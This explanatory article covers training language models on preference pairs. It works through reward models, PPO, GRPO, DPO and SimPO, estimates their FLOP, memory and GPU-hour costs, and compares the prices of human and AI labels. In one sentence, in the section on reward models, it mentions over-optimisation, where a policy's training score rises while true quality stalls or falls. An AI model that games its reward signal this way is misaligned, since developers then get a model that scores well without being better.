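# Data efficiency and computing cost in training language models on preferences

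## Preference pairs and the ways models are trained on them

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next word of existing text. That alone does not make the model helpful or safe to talk to, so developers train it further, usually first on examples of good answers and then on preferences. A person or another model compares two responses to the same prompt and records which is better, and the developers adjust the model to make responses of the better kind more probable. Comparing answers takes less skill than writing them, so a labeller can often tell which of two is better without being able to produce either.

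In one such comparison, a user has heard that garlic is a natural antibiotic and asks whether it helps with colds. The first response says that it can help, "but may make you stink". The second supposes that garlic might be one of the best natural antibiotics, so it would help. The first is labelled as the preferred response. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) adapted the example in *Speech and Language Processing* from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset, and O'Connor (2025) uses it in the lecture *Instructions and Alignment (II)*.

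A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses and a label, which is a judgement of which response is better. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for a training library, shows a pair stored as three text fields named prompt, chosen and rejected. The label can come from a person, from a judge (a language model instructed to compare or score responses) or from a reward model (a scoring model that developers build from earlier labels). The judgement is only relative, and Nathan Lambert notes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen response is often not correct, merely better than the alternative.

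One ranking by a human labeller can produce many preference labels for a single prompt, so prompts, labels and human effort have to be counted separately. Labellers for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant model, ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt at a time (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 comparisons, so four responses yield 6 labels and nine yield 36. The dataset had about 33,000 training prompts, which would give roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million labels at one ranking each. These labels are far from independent. When the researchers shuffled the comparisons into one large dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass, so they switched to processing all the comparisons from each prompt together.

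### From a label to a probability

The garlic label carries one bit of information, while a neural network produces continuous numbers. The usual bridge between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every response has a score and that the chance of one response beating another depends on the two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

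Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the responses, r(x, y) is the score of a response, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1.

Suppose the two garlic answers score 2.5 and 1.5. The gap is 1, and the probability that a labeller picks the first is 1/(1 + e^(−1)) = 1/1.368, or about 73%. A gap of 0 gives 50% and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would also give 73%, because the formula uses only the gap. The scale therefore has no natural zero, so Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores to make the answers their labellers had written average 0.

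Their labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which also gives a rough idea of the size of realistic gaps between answers. If two people each independently pick the better answer with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1−p)², so 72.6% agreement requires p of about 84%. In Bradley-Terry terms that is a gap of roughly 1.6, on the crude assumption that every pair has the same gap.

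### Reward model first, then reinforcement learning

Thinking Machines' developer guide *Learning from Preferences* lists two main ways to train a model on pairwise labels. The older one, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two stages.

The first stage produces the reward model. Developers take a language model, replace the layer that predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) with one that outputs a single number, and fit it to the preference pairs. For one pair, with y_w the preferred response and y_l the rejected one, the loss is

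$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

If the reward model scores the better garlic answer 1 point higher than the worse one, the loss is 0.31. If it scores the worse answer 1 point higher, the loss is 1.31, and the correction to the weights is larger. After the fitting ends, the garlic pair influences the final model only through the reward model's weights.

In the second stage the developers train the policy, which is the language model they actually want to improve. They look for weights θ that maximise

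$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the responses that the policy π_θ produces. The second is a penalty equal to β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from that of the reference model π_ref, a frozen model that is usually a copy of the initial policy. If the policy has become ten times as likely as the reference model to produce a garlic answer, the logarithm of the ratio is 2.3, and with β = 0.1 the penalty lowers that answer's score by 0.23.

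*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives reasons for constraining the policy during training. The reward model is accurate only near the kind of response it learned from, and an unconstrained policy can collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers. Training can also lead to over-optimisation, where the training score keeps improving while true quality stalls or falls.

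Text consists of discrete tokens, so developers cannot differentiate the score directly with respect to the policy's weights. They use reinforcement learning instead, and the standard algorithm in early systems was proximal policy optimization (PPO). *HybridFlow* (Sheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) breaks one PPO iteration into stages. The policy first generates responses to a batch of prompts. Then three other models each process the responses once: the reward model scores them, the reference model supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty, and a value model estimates the expected score. Finally, the optimiser updates the policy and the value model.

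The value model provides a baseline. PPO subtracts the value model's estimate from the reward that a response obtained, and the difference is called the advantage. When the advantage is positive, the response turned out better than expected, and the update raises the probability of its tokens. A clipping rule keeps each update modest by removing the gain from shifting any token's probability by more than a small fraction at a time. People label nothing during this process, and the 31,000 prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used for PPO had no human labels.

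PPO thus keeps four models in memory: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model. Sheng and colleagues explain that the reference and reward models only run forward, so they need memory only for their weights, while the policy and value model also need it for gradients and the optimiser's running statistics. The models can also differ in size. For example, a policy of 7 billion parameters can be used with value and reward models of 70 billion. Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient RLHF*, call four models the minimum, since some systems add more.

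Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does without the value model, typically a network about as large as the policy. The policy instead answers each prompt several times, and the average score of the group becomes the baseline. In its simplest form the advantage of response i is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

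where G is the number of responses in the group. Four garlic answers with scores 2, 1, 1 and 0 have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.71, so their advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Had all four scored the same, every advantage would be zero and the prompt would contribute nothing to the reward part of the update, although the run would still have paid for four responses.

GRPO on preference data therefore keeps the policy (with its training state), the reference model and the reward model in memory. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Lambert describes the saving as a drop from three sets of weights to two, but he leaves the reward model out of both totals, and it is still needed to supply the scores. The reference model is used to compute the KL penalty, which GRPO puts directly into the loss and PPO subtracts from the reward token by token. *Geometric-Mean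 Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a variant of GRPO that drops the penalty, and so the need for a reference model, partly to save memory.

### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, goes from pairs to policy in one stage. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

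D is the set of preference pairs, and 𝔼 is the average over it. As before, x is the prompt, y_w the preferred response, y_l the rejected one and σ the logistic function. π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the policy assigns to the whole response y, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability under the frozen reference model. β is the same coefficient as in the reinforcement learning objective, and a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

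The formula has the shape of the reward-model loss, with β log(π_θ/π_ref) in the place of the score. Rafailov and colleagues justify the substitution as follows. For any score function r, mathematicians already knew the policy that maximises score minus KL penalty:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best policy takes the reference model's probabilities and tilts them towards high scores. Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, and nobody can compute it in practice, because it sums over every possible response. But one can solve the equation for the score:

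$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both garlic answers. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between their scores, so the term cancels, leaving just the policy and the reference model. Every policy therefore implies its own set of scores, and fitting those scores to the labels also trains the policy, so DPO needs no separate reward model.

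At the start the policy equals the reference model, so both logarithms are zero and the loss on the garlic pair is log 2, or 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one. With β = 0.1, the implied gap in scores is only 0.14, which corresponds to a 53% preference. To reach a gap of 1, the ratio between the two probabilities has to grow by a factor of e^10, about 22,000. Small shifts at each token can produce a change this large, because the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities. The gradient is larger for pairs where the rejected answer has the higher implied score.

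The derivation describes the exact optimum, but actual training stops short of it. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, note that there is no theoretical guarantee that a given fall in the DPO loss comes with a rise in expected reward.

Plain DPO keeps two models in memory during training, the policy and the reference model. Lambert points out that one can avoid keeping the reference model in memory by running it over the whole dataset beforehand and storing its log-probabilities.

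### Where the responses come from

These losses don't specify where the responses come from. In offline training, they come from a fixed set collected before the run. In DPO as Rafailov and colleagues describe it, developers sample two responses per prompt from the reference model, have people label them, and then train. Developers often skip the collection and use public pairs, whose responses come from other models. One such set, UltraFeedback-Binarized, has 61,135 training pairs scored by GPT-4. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (Najafi and Fyshe, 2025) combines it with a smaller set. When the model that wrote the public responses is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses, to reduce the mismatch between the two models.

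In online training, the current policy keeps generating new responses to be labelled or scored. Periodic training, also called iterative training, lies between offline and online training. The policy trains for a while on one batch of responses, then a newer version of it generates the next batch. Lanchantin and colleagues place all three kinds of training on one scale using s, the number of policy updates between synchronisations. At each synchronisation, the system copies the latest weights to the model that generates responses. Offline training has s = ∞ and fully online training has s = 1. They also set up runs with s = 5, 10 and 100. Each time an offline run returns to the garlic prompt, it compares the same two answers. A run with s = 100 compares answers from a policy that may be almost 100 updates old.

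People cannot label new responses between one update and the next. Lanchantin and colleagues instead used a reward model to score several responses to each prompt, then took the highest-scoring response as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected. DPO can therefore run online, but it then uses a reward model to label the responses.

PPO and GRPO are usually online in that they train on responses generated during the run, but the human labels used to train their reward model may all predate the run. Developers can update these labels too. Ouyang and colleagues collected some comparisons on responses from PPO-trained policies, though most came from earlier models. *DeepSeekMath* describes repeatedly retraining the reward model on new samples while mixing in 10% of older data.

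### What a run consumes

| Resource | How to count it | What uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | number of distinct prompts | every method; a run can return to the same prompt many times |
| Generated responses | responses, or tokens | collecting pairs, and every step of online training |
| Labels | judgements between two responses | fitting the reward model, or DPO directly |
| Training computation | FLOPs or GPU-hours | updates to the policy, and to any reward or value model |
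| Memory | gigabytes | all models loaded at once, plus gradients and optimiser statistics for those in training |
| Evaluation | test responses and judgements on them | choosing settings, choosing when to stop, the final comparison |

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers and does not depend on the hardware. A GPU-hour is one processor occupied for one hour, and the number of operations completed in that time depends on the processor and on how fully the software uses it.

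The rows overlap because generating responses and labeling them with a reward model also take processor time, whereas human labelers must be paid. Responses can far outnumber questions. DeepSeekMath's reinforcement learning used about 144,000 questions with 64 responses to each, so a single pass over the questions requires about 9.2 million responses. Evaluation is easy to leave out of a budget, but it can also require many responses. Lanchantin and colleagues generated 50 solutions to every mathematics problem in their tests for each model they compared.

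A method can be called "efficient" for saving almost any resource, such as labels, memory or time. Santacroce and colleagues use the word in their title to mean using less memory and less time per sample, and did not set out to reduce the number of labels. The narrower term "data efficiency" means how few labels a method needs to reach a stated quality, and "compute efficiency" means how little computing it needs to do so, measured in FLOPs or GPU-hours.

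A hypothetical example shows why both definitions include the quality reached. Two teams start from the same model and want a win rate of 60%, meaning that a judge prefers the trained model's response to a baseline's in 60% of comparisons. Team A reaches it with 10,000 labels and 400 GPU-hours, and team B with 40,000 labels and 50 GPU-hours, so A's method is more data-efficient and B's is more compute-efficient. With a target of 55%, B's method could be more efficient in both respects. If it improves quickly at first and then slows down, it might pass 55% after 5,000 labels and 6 GPU-hours, while A's needs 6,000 labels and 240 GPU-hours. B's method might never reach a target of 65%, however many labels it uses.

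## How much computing each method needs

Before starting a run, a planner can estimate how much computing it will need from the model's size and the length of its responses. For each token, a language model uses nearly every parameter in one multiplication and one addition. A model with N parameters therefore needs about 2N FLOPs per token, and a forward pass over T tokens (prompt and response together) takes about 2NT FLOPs.

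Training adds a backward pass, which computes gradients for the weights and for each layer's output. Computing each set of gradients takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so the backward pass takes about 4NT operations and a full training pass about 6NT. These estimates exclude the comparisons between tokens in the attention layers, which grow with the square of the sequence length. In Llama-3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, the comparisons add less than 2% at 1,000 tokens and about 16% at 10,000.

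### Counting the steps

A DPO update trains the policy on both responses in a pair, at 6NT each, and runs the reference model forward over both, at 2NT each, for a total of 12NT + 4NT = 16NT per pair. If the developers have already stored the reference model's scores, each pair takes only 12NT.

In GRPO, the policy generates a response with one forward step per token, which takes 2NT in total. The reference model and the reward model each process the response once, taking 2NT each, and training the policy on it takes 6NT. The total is 12NT per response. If PPO's value model is as large as the policy, it adds 2NT for estimating the baseline and 6NT for its own training, so PPO takes 20NT per response.

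| Step | DPO, per pair | GRPO, per response | PPO, per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | none | 2NT | 2NT |
| Reference model | 4NT | 2NT | 2NT |
| Reward model | none | 2NT | 2NT |
| Value estimate | none | none | 2NT |
| Policy update | 12NT | 6NT | 6NT |
| Value model update | none | none | 6NT |
| Total | 16NT | 12NT | 20NT |

These totals assume that all the models are the same size and that the policy trains on each response once. If the policy has 8 billion parameters and the reward model has 70 billion, the reward model needs 17.5NT per response, which is more than all the other steps of GRPO together. PPO systems often make several updates on the same responses, and each extra update adds 12NT.

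Published counts for GRPO differ, mostly because they include different steps. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) gives 10N per token for generation, the reference model and the update, with no reward model. *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (2026) also gives 10N, but its run has no reference model and instead uses 2N for a separate pass in which the policy recomputes the probabilities of its own tokens. The breakdown in *sGPO* (2026) adds up to 10N, but the paper uses 12N as a cautious upper bound. *Neural Thickets* (2026) gives the lowest figures, 8N for GRPO and 14N for PPO, because it leaves out generation and scoring. Adding both, plus the value model's pass before the update for PPO, gives the 12N and 20N above. Switching from a 10N count to an 8N count lowers a method's apparent compute by 20% even though the hardware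 does the same work, so FLOP totals from two papers are directly comparable only if they include the same steps.

The number of responses alone is a poor guide to how much computing a method needs. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* compares GRPO with evolution strategies, a method that generates responses with slightly altered weights and uses only 2N FLOPs per token because it never computes a gradient. Each evolution-strategies run generated 90,000 responses and the GRPO run generated 19,200. GRPO still used 1.2 to 1.3 times as many FLOPs, because it needed five times as many per token and its responses were longer.

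### An example with 8 billion parameters

For a policy with 8 billion parameters and sequences of 1,000 tokens, NT is 8 × 10¹². With 20,000 prompts and one ready-made pair per prompt, one pass of DPO takes 16 × 8 × 10¹² × 20,000, or 2.56 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs. GRPO with 8 responses per prompt processes 160,000 responses, which takes 12 × 8 × 10¹² × 160,000, or 1.54 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, six times as much as DPO.

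Converting these FLOP counts into GPU-hours requires the processor's peak speed and its utilisation, the fraction of that speed the run achieves. Nvidia's A100 peaks at 312 trillion FLOPs per second in the 16-bit arithmetic that developers normally use for training. At 40% utilisation, a good figure for training on fixed text, it completes 4.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs in an hour. At that rate, DPO would take 5.7 GPU-hours and GRPO would take 34.

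| Work, for 20,000 prompts | Cost per prompt | FLOPs | A100-hours at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on ready-made pairs | 16NT | 2.56 × 10¹⁸ | 5.7 |
| Generating two responses for each pair | 4NT | 0.64 × 10¹⁸ | 1.4 |
| Scoring both with a reward model | 4NT | 0.64 × 10¹⁸ | 1.4 |
| GRPO, 8 responses per prompt | 96NT | 15.4 × 10¹⁸ | 34 |
| PPO, 8 responses per prompt | 160NT | 25.6 × 10¹⁸ | 57 |
| Training a reward model on 20,000 pairs | 12NT | 1.92 × 10¹⁸ | 4.3 |

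The comparison favors DPO because it assumes that the response pairs already exist. If the developers have to generate two responses per prompt and score them with a reward model, DPO takes 24NT per pair, or 12NT per response, the same as GRPO. Most of the sixfold gap came from the number of responses per prompt, which was eight for GRPO and two for DPO. The rest came from using ready-made pairs for DPO.

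If the developers instead give DPO the best and worst of eight responses, generation and scoring take 32NT per prompt and training takes 16NT, or 48NT in total. This is half of GRPO's 96NT because DPO trains on only two of the eight responses, while GRPO trains on all of them.

Either method may first require training a reward model. This takes a training pass over both responses in each labelled pair, or 12NT per pair. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, so training on them one by one would take 432NT. Processing the whole ranking together, as the InstructGPT researchers did, takes only one training pass per response, or 54NT. If people label DPO's pairs, DPO needs no compute to score them, but the developers must pay for the labels.

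### Memory

Training a model usually takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight and 8 for the optimiser's two running statistics. A frozen model needs only the 2 bytes for the weight. A model with 8 billion parameters therefore needs 128 GB in training and 16 GB when frozen.

DPO therefore needs at least 144 GB of memory and GRPO at least 160 GB. PPO, which trains two models, needs at least 288 GB. An A100 has 40 or 80 GB, so the software has to split the models across several GPUs even for a short run.

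Actual runs need more than this minimum. *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (Jin, Hamdaqa and Precup, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B (7.6 billion parameters) with GRPO on eight H200 processors. The run needed neither a reference model nor a reward model. The policy takes up 122 GB by the 16-byte rule, or about 15 GB per processor if the software divides it evenly, but memory use peaked at 88.9 GiB per processor. Much of the rest probably held intermediate results for the backward pass, which grow with sequence length, and responses in this run could be up to 10,240 tokens long.

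Generating responses takes extra memory because the model caches intermediate results for all the tokens so far, to avoid recomputing them at every step. In Llama-3-8B, the cache takes about 0.13 GB for a 1,000-token response. An 80 GB processor that holds only the policy's weights has room for the caches of roughly 490 such responses at once. If the reference and reward models are on the same processor, there is room for only about 240, and smaller batches make generation less efficient.

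### Why hours do not follow FLOPs

Generating 1,000 tokens takes the same number of FLOPs as scoring them, but much more time. When the reference model scores a finished response, it processes all the tokens in parallel. For the 8-billion-parameter model this takes 1.6 × 10¹³ FLOPs, which an A100 at peak speed completes in about 0.05 seconds. During generation, each token depends on the ones before it, so the processor must read all 16 GB of weights from memory for every token. At 2 TB per second this takes 8 milliseconds per token, or 8 seconds for the response, and the arithmetic units are idle for more than 99% of that time.

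Batching helps because the processor can read the weights once for many responses. On these figures, an A100 would need to generate about 160 responses at once before arithmetic took as long as reading the weights. In practice, the processor also has to read each response's cache, so it needs even larger batches. The batch also shrinks as responses finish.

All the other responses then have to wait for the longest one. Jin and colleagues generated 512 responses for each step, and an average step took 73 seconds. On a single H200, a response that reached their limit of 10,240 tokens would take at least 32 seconds just to read the weights once per token. If most responses stop after 1,000 tokens, the processors spend much of the generation phase waiting for a few long responses to finish.

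This makes generation's share of GPU-hours much larger than its share of FLOPs. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) counts generation and the policy update for a 4-billion-parameter model, and attributes about a quarter of GRPO's FLOPs to generation, though its figures are estimates rather than hardware measurements. In the 8-billion-parameter example, generation accounts for a sixth of the FLOPs. If generation reaches only 5% utilisation there and everything else still reaches 40%, generation takes 46 GPU-hours and the rest takes 28, so GRPO needs 74 GPU-hours instead of 34. DPO also takes longer if the developers have to produce the pairs, because generating the 40,000 responses would take 11 GPU-hours, twice as long as training on them.

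### Checking the estimates against measured runs

The count works well for DPO, which generates no text during training. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization*, timed one pass of Llama-3-8B training over UltraFeedback on four A100s. DPO took 4 hours 20 minutes. SimPO, a variant without a reference model, took 3 hours 11 minutes, or 73% as long, close to the 75% (12NT/16NT) that the count predicts.

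The paper's own method, GANPO, provides a second check on the count. GANPO compares the internal states of the policy with those of the reference model, so adding it to SimPO means running the reference model, which SimPO alone does not do. The count predicts a 33% increase for those passes alone, and training time rose by 34%. Adding GANPO to DPO, which already runs the reference model, increased the time by only 5%. The paper's times for a smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, cannot be used to check the ratio between DPO and SimPO, because DPO ran on four A100s and SimPO on two H200s.

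The DPO run on Llama-3-8B took 17.3 GPU-hours for about 60,000 pairs, or 5.8 GPU-hours per 20,000 pairs. The example above gave 5.7, but the close match is partly luck, since the real sequences may not have averaged 1,000 tokens. If they averaged 500, the utilisation was about 20% rather than 40%.

*InSPO* (Li, Lan and Qi, 2025) reports similar times for models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Three passes over 60,000 pairs took 8 to 12 hours on four A100s, or 3.6 to 5.3 GPU-hours per pass over 20,000 pairs. The method gives the policy the other response in the pair as extra context, which made training take 18% to 25% longer than with DPO. This increase is smaller than sequence length would suggest, since each of the policy's sequences grows by half if prompts and responses are equally long. Perhaps DPO's shorter sequences left the hardware partly idle.

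The assumption of 40% utilisation is far too high for GRPO. Jin and colleagues report that their run took 151.7 GPU-hours for 900 steps of 512 responses, or 1.2 GPU-seconds per response. At that rate, the example's 160,000 responses would take 53 H200-hours, compared with 11 from the 12NT count at 40% utilisation. The 12NT count also includes a reward model and a reference model, which their run did not have because a program checked the answers and there was no KL penalty. The correct count for their run is therefore 8NT, or 10NT if the software recomputed the policy's probabilities. If responses averaged 1,000 tokens, utilisation was only 5% to 6%. They would have had to average at least 6,000 tokens for utilisation to reach 40%.

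*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* reports a GRPO run in which a model with 3.09 billion parameters generated 14.3 million tokens, about 745 per response. The run used 4.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs and took 5.71 hours, so the whole system averaged 21 trillion FLOPs per second. The peak speed of a single A100 is almost 15 times that.

A planner should therefore not use a utilisation figure from DPO to estimate the computing time for GRPO. At 5% to 10% utilisation, the example's GRPO run takes 140 to 270 A100-hours, or 24 to 48 times as long as DPO on ready-made pairs. The range is wide because it comes from two runs with different models and hardware, so timing a short trial on the planner's own system is safer than relying on this range.

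Jin and colleagues did something similar, timing 100 steps and multiplying by nine. This estimate would be wrong if responses grew longer or shorter later in training. They timed several variants of GRPO the same way. One variant, which gives more credit to unlikely correct answers, took 10% fewer GPU-hours than plain GRPO, although it changes only a little arithmetic on the rewards. Shorter responses or chance could explain the difference, so a 10% advantage in a single short timing run is weak evidence that a method needs less computing.

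### Ways to lower the bill

Storing the reference model's scores gives the smallest saving. In a single pass over the data it saves memory but no FLOPs, because the reference model still has to process every response once. Over three passes, the number Li and colleagues ran with cached scores, the computing per pair falls from 48NT to 40NT. A search over several values of β can use the same stored scores for every run. The scores are valid only for one reference model and one fixed set of responses, so they can't be used for responses that the policy has just generated.

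Reference-free losses such as SimPO avoid those passes altogether. SimPO replaces DPO's score with the average log-probability per token and requires the preferred response to win by a set margin:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the response and γ is the margin. The loss saves 4NT per pair and 16 GB in the example, but it has no term that keeps the policy close to its starting point and has one more setting to tune. Li and colleagues' search grids had nine combinations of β and γ for SimPO and four values of β for DPO. Nine SimPO runs at 12NT per pair take 108NT, and four DPO runs at 16NT take 64NT, so the SimPO search takes more computing in total even though each run takes less.

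SimPO's performance depends on its tuning. In *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU*, Feng and Pilanci (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on four datasets and obtained win rates of 0% to 18% with SimPO, compared with 58% to 68% with DPO. They attribute SimPO's low win rates to its settings. That seems plausible, since SimPO beat DPO on Llama-3-8B in tests by both Jiang and colleagues and Li and colleagues.

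Low-rank adapters (LoRA) mainly save memory. Developers freeze the original weights and train two thin matrices beside each large one, whose product is added to it. At rank 16, the basic setting in Feng and Pilanci's LoRA runs, the adapters for Llama-3-8B have about 42 million parameters, half a percent of the model. Only these parameters need gradients and optimiser statistics. Switching the adapters off also turns the policy back into the reference model, so DPO does not need a second copy. Excluding intermediate results, the minimum memory for DPO falls from 144 GB to about 17 GB. This allowed Feng and Pilanci to run DPO on a single 40 GB A100.

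The saving in computation is smaller. The backward pass must go through every layer to reach the adapters and skips only the gradients of the frozen weights. A training pass takes about 4NT instead of 6NT, which brings DPO from 16NT to 12NT per pair and GRPO from 12NT to 10NT per response. Generation needs as much computation as before, so LoRA shortens a GRPO run only slightly when generation takes most of the hours. The chosen rank also limits how the policy can change. Feng and Pilanci went up to rank 256 for DPO, at which the adapters and their training state need about 11 GB instead of 0.7 GB.

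Asynchronous generation reduces idle time instead. In a synchronous run, all processors wait for the last response before the update begins. In an asynchronous run, some processors generate continuously while others train on finished responses, so a long response no longer holds up the rest. This reduces GPU-hours only by removing the waiting time, because both groups of processors still count toward the total. If half of the 46 GPU-hours of generation in the example were waiting, an ideal asynchronous system would cut the total from 74 GPU-hours to 51.

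The drawback is that the policy trains on responses from slightly older weights, as in the periodic training described in the previous section. The system also has to copy new weights to the generating processors and track which version produced each response. If the developers assign too many processors to either generation or training, that group will again sit idle while it waits for the other.

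Feng and Pilanci make the largest cut in the computing needed for training. Their method, COALA, keeps the language model frozen and trains only a small two-layer network, or head, on its internal features to tell preferred responses from rejected ones. They set this up as a convex problem, so standard algorithms can find the best possible value without much tuning. An 8-billion-parameter model then fits on one RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory.

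COALA reportedly used 17.6% as many FLOPs as DPO with LoRA on Llama-3.1-8B. The saving is surely large, but the exact ratio is uncertain. Running both responses through the frozen model once takes 4NT FLOPs, a third of the 12NT for one pass of DPO with LoRA, so 17.6% is too low unless DPO went over the data more than once. The reported FLOP totals are also far too small for full passes over 59,000 pairs.

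COALA does not change the model itself, so if the frozen features do not capture what makes one response better, the head cannot learn it. With features from Llama-3.1-8B, the head classified 90% of responses correctly on film-review sentiment but only 58% on UltraFeedback, where guessing would give about 50%. Feng and Pilanci nevertheless report that the complete system's win rates on this model roughly match or exceed DPO's.

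Some of the computing also moves from training to use. Since the language model has not changed, the head has to steer it during generation. Every five tokens, the system scores candidate next tokens (five in the paper's setup), and each score requires a forward step of the large model. This adds about one forward step per generated token, which roughly doubles the FLOPs. The time may grow much less, because the five candidates can share one reading of the weights. For the 8-billion-parameter model, after about 120,000 responses of 1,000 tokens each, the extra FLOPs equal those of the example's entire DPO run with LoRA.

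## What a label costs, and when computing can replace it

Some methods need fewer labels but more computing, so a planner has to compare the two in money. Computing can be priced at the rental rate for GPU-hours. The price of a label depends on who or what makes the judgement. Estimates run from over $10 for human work on a single prompt to about a hundredth of a cent for a score from a reward model.

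### What people charge

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* estimates that one human preference costs about $1 or more in 2026, and sometimes above $10 per prompt. It does not give separate estimates for experts and other labellers. The higher figures are probably for expert work, since a specialist who earns $60 an hour and spends ten minutes checking two answers costs $10 per label.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) estimates that labels from trained annotators cost $0.10 to $0.70 each. This may be low, because some of the authors labelled pairs without pay. Each label took 10 seconds to 5 minutes. The team of fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, so 10,000 labels would take them three to five weeks.

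Crowd workers cost less when the task is short. For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), crowd workers checked 5,000 TikTok comments for hate speech at $0.083 each, including a platform fee that added a third to their pay. At the stated £9 an hour, that allows about 19 seconds per comment. Comparing two long responses takes longer. For *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), crowd workers were paid $18 an hour. Their 2,000 comparisons and 4,000 ratings of single responses cost $1,000, an average of $0.17 per judgement. Four workers judged each pair, so a pair cost roughly $0.67. In *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (2024), 2,000 comparisons cost at most $0.36 each.

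*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) also gives $0.67, but for a single human label. The researchers estimated this by multiplying 304 words per example by Google Cloud's list price of $0.11 per 50 words. The estimate leaves out the cost of training annotators and any premium for experts. *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (2024) reuses the number.

In the same calculation, a label from GPT-4 cost $0.06, and AI labels have since become much cheaper. *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* reports a cost of $100 for about 50,000 comparisons by GPT-3.5, or $0.002 each. The 25,974 labels from GPT-5.2 in the TikTok study cost $28, or $0.0011 each, though labeling a short comment takes far fewer tokens than labeling a preference pair.

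### Computing the price of an AI judge

He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SP2DPO*, give a formula for the cost of AI annotation. For a single judge model it becomes

$$C = N \cdot m \cdot \rho \cdot \frac{T_{\mathrm{in}}\,p_{\mathrm{in}} + T_{\mathrm{out}}\,p_{\mathrm{out}}}{10^6}$$

N is the number of pairs and m the number of calls per pair. The factor ρ allows for retries, so ρ = 1.05 means 5% of calls need repeating. T_in and T_out are the input and output tokens per call, and p_in and p_out are their prices per million tokens.

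Suppose developers use a language model to judge 10,000 pairs of responses, with 200 tokens in each prompt and 800 in each response. With 200 tokens of instructions, each call has 2,000 input tokens, and a short explanation with a verdict might take 300 output tokens. Judges can favour whichever response comes first, so the developers have each pair judged twice, once in each order. With 5% retries, this makes 21,000 calls, 42 million input tokens and 6.3 million output tokens. The table uses October 2026 list prices from *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) and, for the Gemini model, *DuoCook* (2026).

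| Judge | Input / output price per million tokens | Cost of 10,000 pairs | Cost per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $735 | $0.074 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $294 | $0.029 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $147 | $0.015 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | $0.30 / $2.50 | $28 | $0.003 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $0.15 / $0.60 | $10 | $0.001 |

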